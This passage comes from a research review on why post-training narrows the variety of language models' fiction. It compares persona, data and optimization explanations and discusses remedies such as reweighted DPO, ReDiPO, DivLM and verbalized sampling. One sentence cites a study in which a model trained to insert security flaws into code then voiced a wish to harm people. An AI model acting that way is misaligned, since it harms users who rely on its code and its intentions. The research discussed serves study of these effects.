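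The roles closest to the default include generalist and interpreter, while "poet" is among the farthest in Gemma and Qwen. When the researchers pushed two base models towards the assistant end of this direction, the models more often completed sentences about their purpose in the voice of therapists and consultants. Llama also described itself as creative, curious or open-minded less often. So post-training seems to have built its assistant partly from a not especially artistic type of person already present in the pretraining text.

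Pushing finished models away from the assistant persona made them more likely to take on other identities. When told to be an economist, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. But when the researchers pushed much harder, Llama and Gemma both settled into a mystical, theatrical voice. Moving a model away from the assistant persona therefore doesn't necessarily restore its earlier range of voices, and may only replace one voice with another.

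Lu and colleagues also tracked the models through simulated conversations. Requests for a specific authorial voice moved them away from the assistant end of the axis, while conversations about writing help in general stayed within the assistant's usual range. That would explain why an ordinary request for a story gets one written in the assistant persona. However, the study didn't measure how varied the models' writing was. Generating fifty stories per prompt at several positions along the axis, while keeping the prompt and weights unchanged, would test the hypothesis directly.

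In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's ordinary answers, its answers in four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog) and its stories. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, and identified a handful of features that make text more assistant-like, for example by adding offers of help or mentions of being an AI.

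These features stayed active when the model played a role. In stories, they were active at the earliest of the three layers examined and inactive at the other two. Other features, which make prose more vivid and literary, were active in stories and mostly inactive in ordinary answers. When Danilov and colleagues suppressed two of these, characters became simpler and the assistant's usual preamble often came back.

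This is evidence against the idea that the assistant's chat voice carries over into fiction, but the persona hypothesis is about the author, whose habits needn't show up as offers of help. A story about a kindly lighthouse keeper could reflect the assistant's taste in plots without activating any of these features. The researchers also generated only 50 tokens per sample, too few for a plot. The finding about roles applies more directly. Telling a chat model that it is a particular novelist may produce the assistant playing a novelist, which could explain why Hamilton's descriptions of authors made so little difference.

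### A cause or a description

SFT and preference optimization create the assistant persona, so using the persona to explain their effects can seem circular. Saying that the model writes like an assistant because it has become one adds little beyond naming the training stages.

The persona explanation is more useful if it predicts how training on one kind of text changes a model's writing of another kind. Marks and colleagues argue that each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that response. Their best-known case is a model that learned to insert security flaws into code and then expressed a wish to harm people. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the broader change didn't occur, since writing bad code on request isn't evidence of bad character. By the same logic, training on a few hundred thousand tidy explanations could change the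 character a model adopts when it writes a ghost story, even if the training data contained no fiction.

Researchers could test this hypothesis by removing every story and poem from an SFT dataset, training a base model on the rest and measuring how varied its fiction is. If the stories narrowed anyway, neither imitation of narrow examples nor raters' taste in stories could explain it. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3, which never learned to be assistants, kept nearly all of their story diversity. This is what the hypothesis predicts, but their training hardly changed the stories in any way.

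The persona hypothesis is most useful for explaining SFT, where the other two explanations are weakest. SFT introduces the chat format and the assistant's voice, and Olmo 3's stories lost most of their variety there. The hypothesis is less useful for explaining DPO. The persona is already established by then, yet DPO made Olmo's five continuations of the same opening much more alike in style. Sharpening explains this result better, because saying that preference training makes the assistant more set in its ways only restates it.

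## Experiments that change the data or the objective

Most of the evidence for the three explanations comes from models that developers had already trained. Experiments can test causes more directly, and researchers have run two kinds. In the first, they rerun a training stage with one ingredient changed. If the stories stay varied, that ingredient was part of the cause. In the second, they give a finished assistant extra training to make its stories more varied. This is less informative because the extra training may work in a way unrelated to how the model lost its variety.

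### Giving unusual stories more weight

Slocum and colleagues' entropy term makes DPO sharpen a model less. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how much each pair of stories counts in training. It uses WritingPrompts, where Reddit votes show which of two stories for the same prompt readers preferred.

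For each story, they calculated the average embedding distance from the other stories for the same prompt. They rescaled these distances so that the most typical story gets a weight of 0 and the weights average 1. If δ is the weight of the preferred story and m is the DPO margin, the loss for a pair changes from −log σ(m) to:

−δ log σ(m)

Suppose four stories have average distances of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Their weights are 0, 0, 1.33 and 2.67. A pair has no effect on training if the preferred story is one of the two most typical, and it counts 2.67 times as much as in ordinary DPO if the preferred story is the most unusual one.

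Chung and colleagues also weighted ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which trains a base model without a separate SFT stage. Its loss combines imitation of the preferred story y_w with a comparison of the two stories' odds, where the odds of a text with probability p are p/(1 − p). The weight multiplies both parts:

−δ [log π(y_w) + λ log σ(log(odds(y_w)/odds(y_l)))]

At least half of the prompts had only two stories. The two were equally far from each other, so both got a weight of 1 and training on those prompts was ordinary DPO or ORPO. The weighting still increased diversity with both methods. The best model, a Llama 3.1 8B trained with weights for both meaning and style, wrote stories nearly as varied in meaning as the human ones and slightly less varied in style. Its average score from a reward model trained on Reddit votes was close to GPT-4o's.

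Five of the researchers then compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them:

| | More varied set | Set with the best story |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO against GPT-4o | 100% to 0% | 68% to 24% |
| Weighted DPO against ordinary DPO | 62% to 26% | 50% to 34% |

Only the second row isolates the effect of the weighting. The difference in diversity in that row was statistically significant, but the judges agreed with one another only slightly better than chance (0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4o).

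The gap between these models and commercial assistants is much larger. Even the models trained with ordinary DPO wrote more varied stories than GPT-4o did when GPT-4o was asked to avoid resembling its earlier attempts. Chung and colleagues suggest that this is because their training data had varied human stories for each prompt. If so, DPO doesn't have to leave a model as narrow as GPT-4o. But these models were also trained on Reddit stories straight after pretraining and were never trained to be assistants, so the persona hypothesis would predict the same result.

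Some of the added variety may come from stories that stray from the prompt. Given the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now", GPT-4o wrote four stories about someone newly in charge and full of self-doubt. One of the weighted model's stories was about a child diver whose family hunts sea spirits, which has no obvious connection to the prompt.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* later tested weighted DPO and found much worse writing than the original evaluation had. Three people rated the stories 1.79 out of 5 for quality, and an automatic check found only 1.7% of them complete. The original judges had read summaries, which would hide a missing ending or clumsy prose. The later study didn't test ordinary DPO on the same stories, so the weighting may not be the cause. A model with extra pretraining on novels also finished only 11% of its stories, which suggests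 that the human-written training text was at least part of the problem.

### Preferring the less common of two good answers

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, kept the ordinary DPO loss and changed which response in each pair counts as preferred. Their method, ReDiPO, starts from a finished assistant. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses from the assistant and 16 from its base model, and had the assistant rewrite the base model's responses in its own style without changing the content. They removed unsafe and low-quality responses, then scored how unusual each remaining response r was:

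D(r) = 1 − (highest similarity between r and any other response to the prompt)

They paired only responses with similar reward scores and labeled the one with the higher D as preferred. Because the two responses are about equally good, the label mostly reflects which one is more unusual.

They tested the method on NoveltyBench, counting how many of ten responses to a prompt were meaningfully different:

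| | Qwen3-4B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.78 | 8.17 | 8.79 |
| Finished assistant | 2.56 | 5.57 | 5.16 |
| After more ordinary DPO | 2.56 | 5.17 | 3.67 |
| After ReDiPO | 6.00 | 7.43 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO closed 55% to 72% of the gap between assistant and base model. The assistants became slightly less likely to comply with harmful requests, and their scores on general tests mostly held up, though Llama got worse at following exact instructions. For comparison, Samuel and colleagues trained a Qwen model with Chung and colleagues' weighted DPO. It gave more varied answers than a ReDiPO model trained on the same prompts but complied with 29.6% of harmful requests, compared with 7.5% for the ReDiPO model.

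A control on Olmo 3 is the most useful result for identifying a cause. When Samuel and colleagues ran DPO on pairs picked at random from the same filtered responses, the score was 5.76, barely above the assistant's 5.57. So neither the base model's ideas nor another round of DPO was enough without a preference for unusual responses. Ordinary DPO, which preferred the response with the higher reward, made Llama's answers clearly less varied. DPO can therefore widen or narrow a model's range, depending on which responses are labelled as preferred.

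This fits the optimization account, but it doesn't show that the preference data used to train the original assistants favoured typical responses. NoveltyBench also isn't mainly a test of fiction, and Samuel and colleagues didn't measure variety in long creative texts.

One creative prompt asked for a monster for a game set underground. The finished Qwen model kept producing translucent spirits of lost children, with names like Hollow Echo and Glimmermaw. After ReDiPO, its monsters included a stone spider and a watcher made of broken glass. But of the three new monsters the paper excerpts, two have names starting with "Gloom", and one still comes from a lost child.

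### Adding the assistant back in portions

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, from October 2026, describes a method called DivLM. The researchers first continued pretraining a base model on 18 million tokens of novels and stories. To make it follow instructions again, they calculated how post-training had changed the weights of the original model and added back a fraction s of that change:

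new weights = weights after the novels + s × (assistant weights − base weights)

As s increased from 0 to 1, the stories followed the prompt more closely and were more often complete, but less varied. This is fairly direct evidence that the weight changes that make a model a useful assistant also narrow its fiction. The Llama assistant had been through several stages, so the test can't show which one was responsible. Researchers could use Olmo's public checkpoints to add back the changes from SFT and DPO separately.

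The researchers settled on s = 0.6 and then used reinforcement learning. The reward was higher when a group of ten stories had a good mix of genres, tones, styles and names, provided the stories met a minimum standard of quality. Three people rated sets of five stories by the resulting model and two alternatives, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DQO, which rewards quality and differences between embeddings | 4.01 | 2.82 |
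| Weighted DPO | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 |

The raters didn't score the original assistant. On the automatic measures, DivLM raised its average diversity reward from 0.378 to 0.705, while the same reinforcement learning applied directly to the assistant reached only 0.447. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen kinds of story the model already writes occasionally, and the assistant's stories are too similar to begin with.

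### What the scores leave out

Rewarding variety increases the kind of variety the reward measures, but other kinds can decrease. In another version of DivLM, the researchers rewarded only embedding distance. The distance reached 0.230, about the same as with the full reward, but compared with the model before reinforcement learning, the score for varied tone fell from 0.53 to 0.36 and the score for varied style from 0.55 to 0.24.

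Length can cause a similar problem. Common diversity measures favour shorter texts, so training a model to score well on one could teach it to write less. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) reports that the reward models used in preference optimization also favour shorter texts. It therefore used preference pairs in which both responses were the same length. Training on only 3,000 of these pairs made Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 models more varied in wording and meaning on creative tasks, so models can gain diversity without writing less.

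*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, looked at a story's emotional arc and its type of opening, two patterns that standard measures can miss. Variety in both collapsed even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. A preliminary diagnosis is that the preference data contain implicit signals favouring certain arcs and openings, which training exploits and amplifies.

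Sixteen stories could have different settings and characters but all open with the weather and move from grief to comfort. If raters like that arc, favoring the story with the most unusual content won't counteract their preference, because every story in the set may share the arc. So when one of these methods increases embedding distance, it may have made the stories' subject matter more varied without changing their structure.

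### Whether SFT narrows by nature

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* has the clearest test for fiction. The researchers drew training sets of about 200,000 stories each from SimpleStories, a large set of synthetic short stories labeled by topic. The sets were spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. The researchers fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on each set and measured how varied the topics of the new stories were. With ordinary SFT, models trained on more topics wrote stories on a wider range of topics. The method and the amount of data were the same each time, so the range of topics in the training set must have caused the difference.

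The paper also reports that models fine-tuned on more examples from a general instruction dataset wrote less varied stories. This makes sense if the dataset is narrow and the model learns to match it more closely, but it would be strange if the problem were overfitting to too few examples.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* gives a more general account. It measures collision, the probability C that two independent responses to the same prompt match. Averaged over many training runs, the difference between the model's collision and its target's is:

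variance between runs + squared bias + 2 × (target · bias)

Here the bias is the difference between the average model's probabilities and the target's. The first two terms always push towards narrowness. For example, suppose the target is an even choice between two endings, and half of the runs give 60–40 while the other half give 40–60. The average matches the target exactly, but each model has a collision of 0.52, compared with 0.50 for the target.

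The third term can be negative. If one ending appears 90% of the time in the target text and the model so far produces it only 70% of the time, the collision is 0.82 for the target and 0.58 for the model, so the model is more varied than the text it is learning from.

The researchers tested this on opinion surveys and computer programs. Before SFT, three of four finished chat models gave matching survey answers about 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After SFT on roughly 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. One model started near the human level, became much narrower at first, and recovered only with more data. For code, two models initially wrote more varied programs than human programmers did and two wrote less varied ones. SFT moved all four towards the human level.

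So plain SFT on varied human responses can undo a collapse, at least for survey answers. The paper also proves that the gap in collision can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, but this bound is of little help with fiction. An error of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 6 nats over a 600-token story. The bound is then about 2.4, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

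In Chung and colleagues' experiment, models trained with SFT on human stories produced less varied writing than humans did, but more varied writing than commercial assistants did. The sampling settings excluded unlikely words, which may explain some of the gap between the models and humans. The rest could come from limited data or from the standard loss that GEM was designed to replace. SFT may therefore cause some narrowing by itself, but the data seem to matter more.

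### Changing only how the story is told

If the data are the main problem, one solution is to learn how to write from them but not what to write about. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* separates the two by introducing a plan z for each response y to a prompt x:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The first factor covers the choice of subject, and the second covers the writing. Ordinary SFT changes both. The researchers pretrained models on documents with short tags for details such as topic, setting and characters. During SFT, they inserted tags before each response but trained almost entirely on the response, so the model's choice of tags stayed close to what it had learned in pretraining. When asked for a story, the model first writes tags and then a story to match.

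The researchers measured the average entropy of eight story attributes, such as location and genre. In the 2.5-billion-parameter models, it was 8.56 for an ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the new method, which avoided about 85% of the loss. Both methods used the same SFT examples, so learning from them didn't have to narrow the model's range as much as ordinary SFT did. However, the full benefit required tags in pretraining. When the researchers applied the new SFT method to an ordinary 1-billion-parameter base model, average entropy was 7.06, compared with 6.64 for ordinary SFT and 7.67 for the full method.

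*CreativeInstruct* changes the responses themselves. Its researchers had a base model and a finished model write each response together. The finished model supplied punctuation and words where there was little doubt about what came next, and the base model supplied words where many continuations were possible. They put special markers around the base model's passages and fine-tuned the finished model on 12,000 of these responses. The new model learned to produce the markers itself. As a control, they fine-tuned on the same responses without markers. These are the scores for differences in plot structure:

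| | Finished model | Fine-tuned without markers | Fine-tuned with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.366 | 0.523 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.442 | 0.456 | 0.523 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.416 | 0.396 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 | 0.475 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.466 | 0.376 | 0.478 |

For Llama, the mixed responses account for most of the gain. The results for the Qwen models are less consistent, and in the two largest models the same responses without markers made plots more alike. People rated stories by the models with markers as more creative than those by the finished models in 70.3% of comparisons. But an AI judge scored the stories by the models with markers lower for coherence and relevance in all five models.

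### Why a remedy may not reveal the cause

Adding creativity markers to the training data helps assistants write less similar stories, probably because the markers let the model switch between two kinds of writing. Tags in pretraining work in a similar way. Both methods add something that ordinary models never had, but nobody thinks the lack of markers caused the similarity, so the success of either method is weak evidence about what did.

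SimpleStories and the random-pair control for ReDiPO are better evidence, because each changed only one thing. They show that SFT on narrow data can narrow a model, and that the choice of preferred responses determines whether DPO does. We don't yet know how much of the loss in Olmo 3 or Tülu 3 comes from these causes, because nobody has rerun either recipe with more varied responses to the same prompts.

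The persona explanation is also largely untested. Chung and colleagues replaced typical assistant data with human stories, but this removed the assistant persona as well. SimpleStories shows that narrow data can reduce variety even when the format and the apparent author stay the same, but it doesn't rule out an additional effect from the persona. To test for that effect, researchers could keep all of an assistant's ordinary training data and add many different human stories for each story prompt, in the usual chat template. If the assistant still told much the same story every time, narrow examples could not fully explain the lack of variety.

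## Recovering variety from a finished model

Retraining can make an assistant's stories more varied, but it changes the weights, so it can't show what the assistant could do before. Variety is suppressed if the same weights can still produce it under another prompt or another way of sampling, and lost if they can't.

Taken literally, this definition means variety can never be lost, because a language model gives every token some probability and so could in principle write any story. A practical definition has to count variety as lost if the model can't produce it in a reasonable number of attempts without writing worse. If one story in 20 is about something other than a lighthouse, a patient user will find it. If it's one in ten million, stories about anything else are effectively lost.

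Removing the chat template restores some variety, but some of it probably appears because the model no longer follows the prompt. Keeping the template and changing the request is a cleaner test.

### Asking for five stories and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who attribute the narrowing to raters' preference for typical text, proposed a workaround called verbalized sampling. The user asks for five stories, each with its probability, instead of one story. The researchers compared 30 stories from six such requests with 30 stories from 30 ordinary requests. They also tried asking for five stories without probabilities, which shows how much of the effect comes from requesting a list.

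The first three rows give the average embedding distance, as a percentage, across finished models that included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The last three give people's ratings of how different two outputs were, from 1 to 4:

| | Ordinary request | List only | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, distance | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, distance | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, distance | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
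| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Stories from separate replies must have become more varied too. The model can see the earlier stories as it writes five in one reply, but that can't explain all of the increase. Thirty stories form 435 pairs, and only 60 of them come from the same reply. If the other 375 had stayed at the ordinary average distance of 22.2%, the 60 would need to average 113% to bring the overall figure to 34.7%, and the maximum is 100%.

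Measured by embedding distance, the list alone accounts for 66% of the gain for poems and 59% for stories. Human raters, however, saw almost no benefit from the list for stories (0.02 of a total gain of 0.32) and a modest benefit for poems, while for jokes the list accounted for nearly all of the gain. The probabilities therefore seem to matter most for stories, but the exact shares are uncertain because the raters judged only 90 pairs per task across all three methods.

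*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking a model for probabilities adds little for simple questions with many short answers. It compared the share of possible answers covered by verbalized sampling and by a plain request for all the answers. With up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 89.8% and the original verbalized prompt 68.6%. Most of that gap came from where the instructions were placed. The original prompt goes in the system message, and the plain request covered only 68.1% when it went there too. Asking for probabilities helped Llama 8B slightly when the instructions were in the user's message, and clearly when they were in the system message. These short answers are more like jokes than stories, so the result fits the human ratings reasonably well.

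It isn't clear why stating probabilities should help with stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more varied responses when Zhang and colleagues asked for responses with lower probabilities, so the number may simply work as an instruction about how unusual the responses should be.

Asking for several responses at once increased variety but lowered the quality scores from an AI judge. The drop was smaller for larger models. Longer lists of responses brought more variety and lower quality. Verbalized sampling doesn't undo post-training in general, since the models still refused about 97% of harmful requests, compared with 98% under ordinary prompting.

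### What the 66.8% refers to

Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity. This figure comes from the Tülu 3 poems, where the base model scored 45.4% and the DPO checkpoint 10.8% with an ordinary request. Verbalized sampling raised the DPO checkpoint's score by 182.6%, to about 30.5%, roughly two thirds of the base model's.

That isn't the same as recovering two thirds of what training removed, because the DPO checkpoint hadn't lost everything. The loss was 34.6 points and the method restored 19.7 of them, or 57%. (The text of the paper's ICLR submission gives scores about half as large for the same experiment, but the proportions are nearly the same.)

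With an ordinary request, the score after DPO was roughly half the score after SFT. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed about the same throughout post-training. By this measure, a different prompt could recover almost all the variety lost during DPO, and the variety it couldn't recover was already missing after SFT.

This difference between the stages would be important if it held up, but the evidence comes from a single series of checkpoints, and some of the missing third may just be drift in the base model's poems.

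### Letting the base model choose among the finished model's words

*Mind the Gap* introduces a different method, conformative decoding, which runs the finished model and its base model side by side. At each step, the program first keeps only the finished model's likeliest tokens, enough to cover 95% of its probability. It then scores each remaining token x as:

γ log p_finished(x) + (1 − γ) log p_base(x)

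The program converts these scores back into probabilities and draws a token. When γ is 0.5, the value the researchers used, each token's new probability is proportional to the square root of the product of its two original probabilities.

Suppose the finished model is choosing a setting:

| Setting | Finished model | Base model | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Market | 6% | 30% | 31% |
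| Spaceship | 3% | 30% | 0% |

Other settings make up the rest. The market becomes five times as likely as before. The base model gives the spaceship the same probability as the market, but the spaceship disappears because the lighthouse and the market already cover 95% of the finished model's probability.

The researchers tested five models on the same story prompts as before, using the chat template. Diversity within prompts rose significantly for all but Llama 3.1 8B, whose n-gram diversity fell. Recall and MAUVE, which compare the whole collection with human stories, improved for all five, and precision held steady. The researchers describe the gains as modest. Mixing the two models before discarding unlikely tokens increased diversity more, but it often produced bad writing.

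According to the paper, a higher γ would increase diversity. But in the formula as printed, γ is the weight on the finished model, so a higher value should reduce diversity.

Conformative decoding can't settle whether variety is lost or suppressed, because it also uses the base model's weights, and any added variety in the stories may have come from them. It does show that the finished model could have written each of these stories by itself, since every token picked was among that model's own likely choices, though it would have picked the market less often than the base model.

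### What a higher temperature can restore

Changing the temperature is a fairer test because it involves only the finished model. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. If training had only sharpened a single choice, the right temperature would restore the original probabilities exactly. For example, suppose a base model picks a lighthouse 60% of the time and a market 40%. If training raises both probabilities to the fifth power and rescales them, they become 88% and 12%. Sampling at a temperature of 5 brings back 60% and 40%.

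Unfortunately, the same temperature applies to every other word in the story. In most places only a small part of the vocabulary makes sense, but the model gives all the other tokens a little probability too. For example, a model might spread 99.9% of its probability evenly over 100 suitable tokens and 0.1% over 99,900 unsuitable ones:

| Temperature | Chance of an unsuitable token | Unsuitable tokens in a 500-token story |
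|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 1.5 | 9.1% | 45 |

In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) prove for a simplified model that coverage of good text falls once the temperature passes a certain point. Coverage typically rises before that point and eventually drops below its level at a temperature of 1. Entropy keeps rising throughout, so diversity would appear to keep increasing on a measure that ignores whether the text makes sense. They conclude that temperature is only useful for adjusting a model that has learned broad coverage in training.

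The harm from sampling at high temperature is concentrated at particular positions in the text. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) found positions in mathematics problems where drawing a less likely token turns a correct solution into a wrong one, such as where the model writes an intermediate sum. They trained a small classifier to recognize these positions and used the most likely token there, which gave a better balance of accuracy and variety at high temperatures. Fiction presumably has such positions too. For example, a hero could be given many different names at first mention, but later mentions have to match. However, Troshin and colleagues could label risky positions by checking final answers, which stories don't have.

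In D K and Hatzel's comparison, raising the temperature helped Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint but hardly affected the DPO checkpoint. Temperature therefore seems to restore less variety after DPO, whereas verbalized sampling restored more. If one method fails to recover variety, that is weak evidence that the variety is gone.

### Models that can describe but not sample

Jang, Kim and Lee's *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026) helps explain why changing the request can work where temperature fails. They asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1, it answered A every time. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

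They tried eight ways of asking for one sample at a time, including examples, warnings about bias and step-by-step procedures. They scored each by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target probabilities and the observed ones. In the example above, answering A every time scores 0.3. All eight averaged at least 0.43 over five tasks. The average was 0.03 when the model described the distribution, either as a list of examples or as stated probabilities.

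A sampling procedure didn't help because it needs a random number, and the model doesn't pick numbers randomly. When asked for an integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Similarly, models told to avoid the names they used most often repeatedly used other names instead.

Raising the temperature can't fix this either. On some tasks, the scores (logits) of the two likeliest tokens differed by 14 or more. A 70–30 split requires a difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Since temperature divides the difference, reducing 14 to 0.85 takes a temperature of about 16.5, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

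Jang and colleagues also traced the problem through OLMo 2's checkpoints. The average distance from the target was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO increased the distance by about the same amount. Base models were already unreliable samplers, and those of all three families tested failed on both targets with five options.

These results are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than they seem, because the prompts stated the target. A model can describe a 70–30 split by repeating the prompt. A second test, on 100 questions from American opinion surveys, avoids this problem. The model's answers were at a distance of 0.46 from the real ones when it simulated one respondent at a time, and 0.22 when it was asked directly for the distribution of answers. The model must have had information about public opinion that was missing from its individual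 answers.

Zhang and colleagues found much the same with US states. When asked to list all the states with probabilities, GPT-4.1 gave figures fairly close to how often each state appears as an answer in a large collection of web text, but its ordinary answers were mostly the same few states.

Jang and colleagues consider their way of asking for a description essentially the same as verbalized sampling, and the two did about equally well on the surveys. In both, the model lists the options with their probabilities, and a program can then make the random choice instead of the model. A writer could do this with fiction by asking for 50 settings and their probabilities, drawing one at random, and requesting a story set there.

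It is unknown how far this would restore the range of whole stories, because Jang and colleagues tested no fiction, and a model can list settings far more easily than everything that makes one story unlike another. Drawing the setting at random wouldn't help if all 50 stories still ended with the hero learning the same lesson. A model may also be unable to write a good unhappy ending, even if it correctly estimates that 30% of stories end badly.

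Rewording a request can also draw out answers that a fixed prompt does not. On five open-ended survey tasks, paraphrasing the question from call to call raised the entropy of the answers by an average of 0.98 nats across four open models. Changing only superficial features such as spacing raised it by 0.01. Because the weights did not change, this is further evidence of suppression. But part of the variety comes from the user's different wordings, and the model may still give nearly the same answer to each version.

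### Is the collapse in the weights?

Karouzos and colleagues appear to reject all this. They conclude that training determines the collapse and that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, without further training.

Their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. The only such change they tested on post-trained models was suppressing the written reasoning, which restored little variety in stories. They tried a second temperature, but only on the base model. They didn't ask for lists or probabilities, and they didn't try conformative decoding, although they cite the paper that introduced it. Their evidence does support the milder claim that post-training data and learned weights, as well as the sampling method, can shape the loss of variety. *PRISM* (2026), a later paper on increasing diversity, cites them for that claim.

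Much of the remaining disagreement is about wording, because the collapse can be in a model's weights even though the variety is only suppressed. For example, a model may write about a lighthouse keeper whenever someone asks for a story, but include a lighthouse, a night market and a stranded spaceship when someone asks for five stories with probabilities. Training put the collapse in the weights, and it recurs with every ordinary request, but the same weights produce variety when the request changes.

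Zhang and colleagues disagree with Karouzos and colleagues about whether users can recover variety without retraining, and the results favour Zhang and colleagues. Verbalized sampling made stories more varied by both embedding distance and human ratings, without changing the weights. A weaker version of Karouzos and colleagues' claim could still be right, because no method has yet fully restored the base model's diversity to a finished model's stories or poems without using the base model or further training.

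It's also unclear whether verbalized sampling brings back the base model's variety, as Zhang and colleagues believe, or produces some other kind. Embedding distance can't distinguish the two, because a finished model could match the base model's score with stories about a baker, a clockmaker and a librarian, without ever producing the base model's stories about war and failed marriages.

To find out, researchers could collect a large set of stories from a base model, have readers pick out the good ones, and sort those by plot. They would ask the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints for stories of the same length, using ordinary requests, lists and verbalized sampling. They would then count how many of the base model's good plots appeared as the number of samples grew. A second sample from the base model would show how much overlap to expect by chance. Taking only one story from each reply would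 keep the model from varying its stories just because it could see the previous ones.

If a checkpoint's count under some prompt came close to that of the second base sample, training would have only suppressed the missing plots. If the count levelled off well below that under every prompt tried, the plots would be lost for practical purposes, though another prompt might still produce them. Testing each checkpoint would also show whether DPO mostly suppresses variety while SFT permanently removes some of it, as the Tülu poems suggest.
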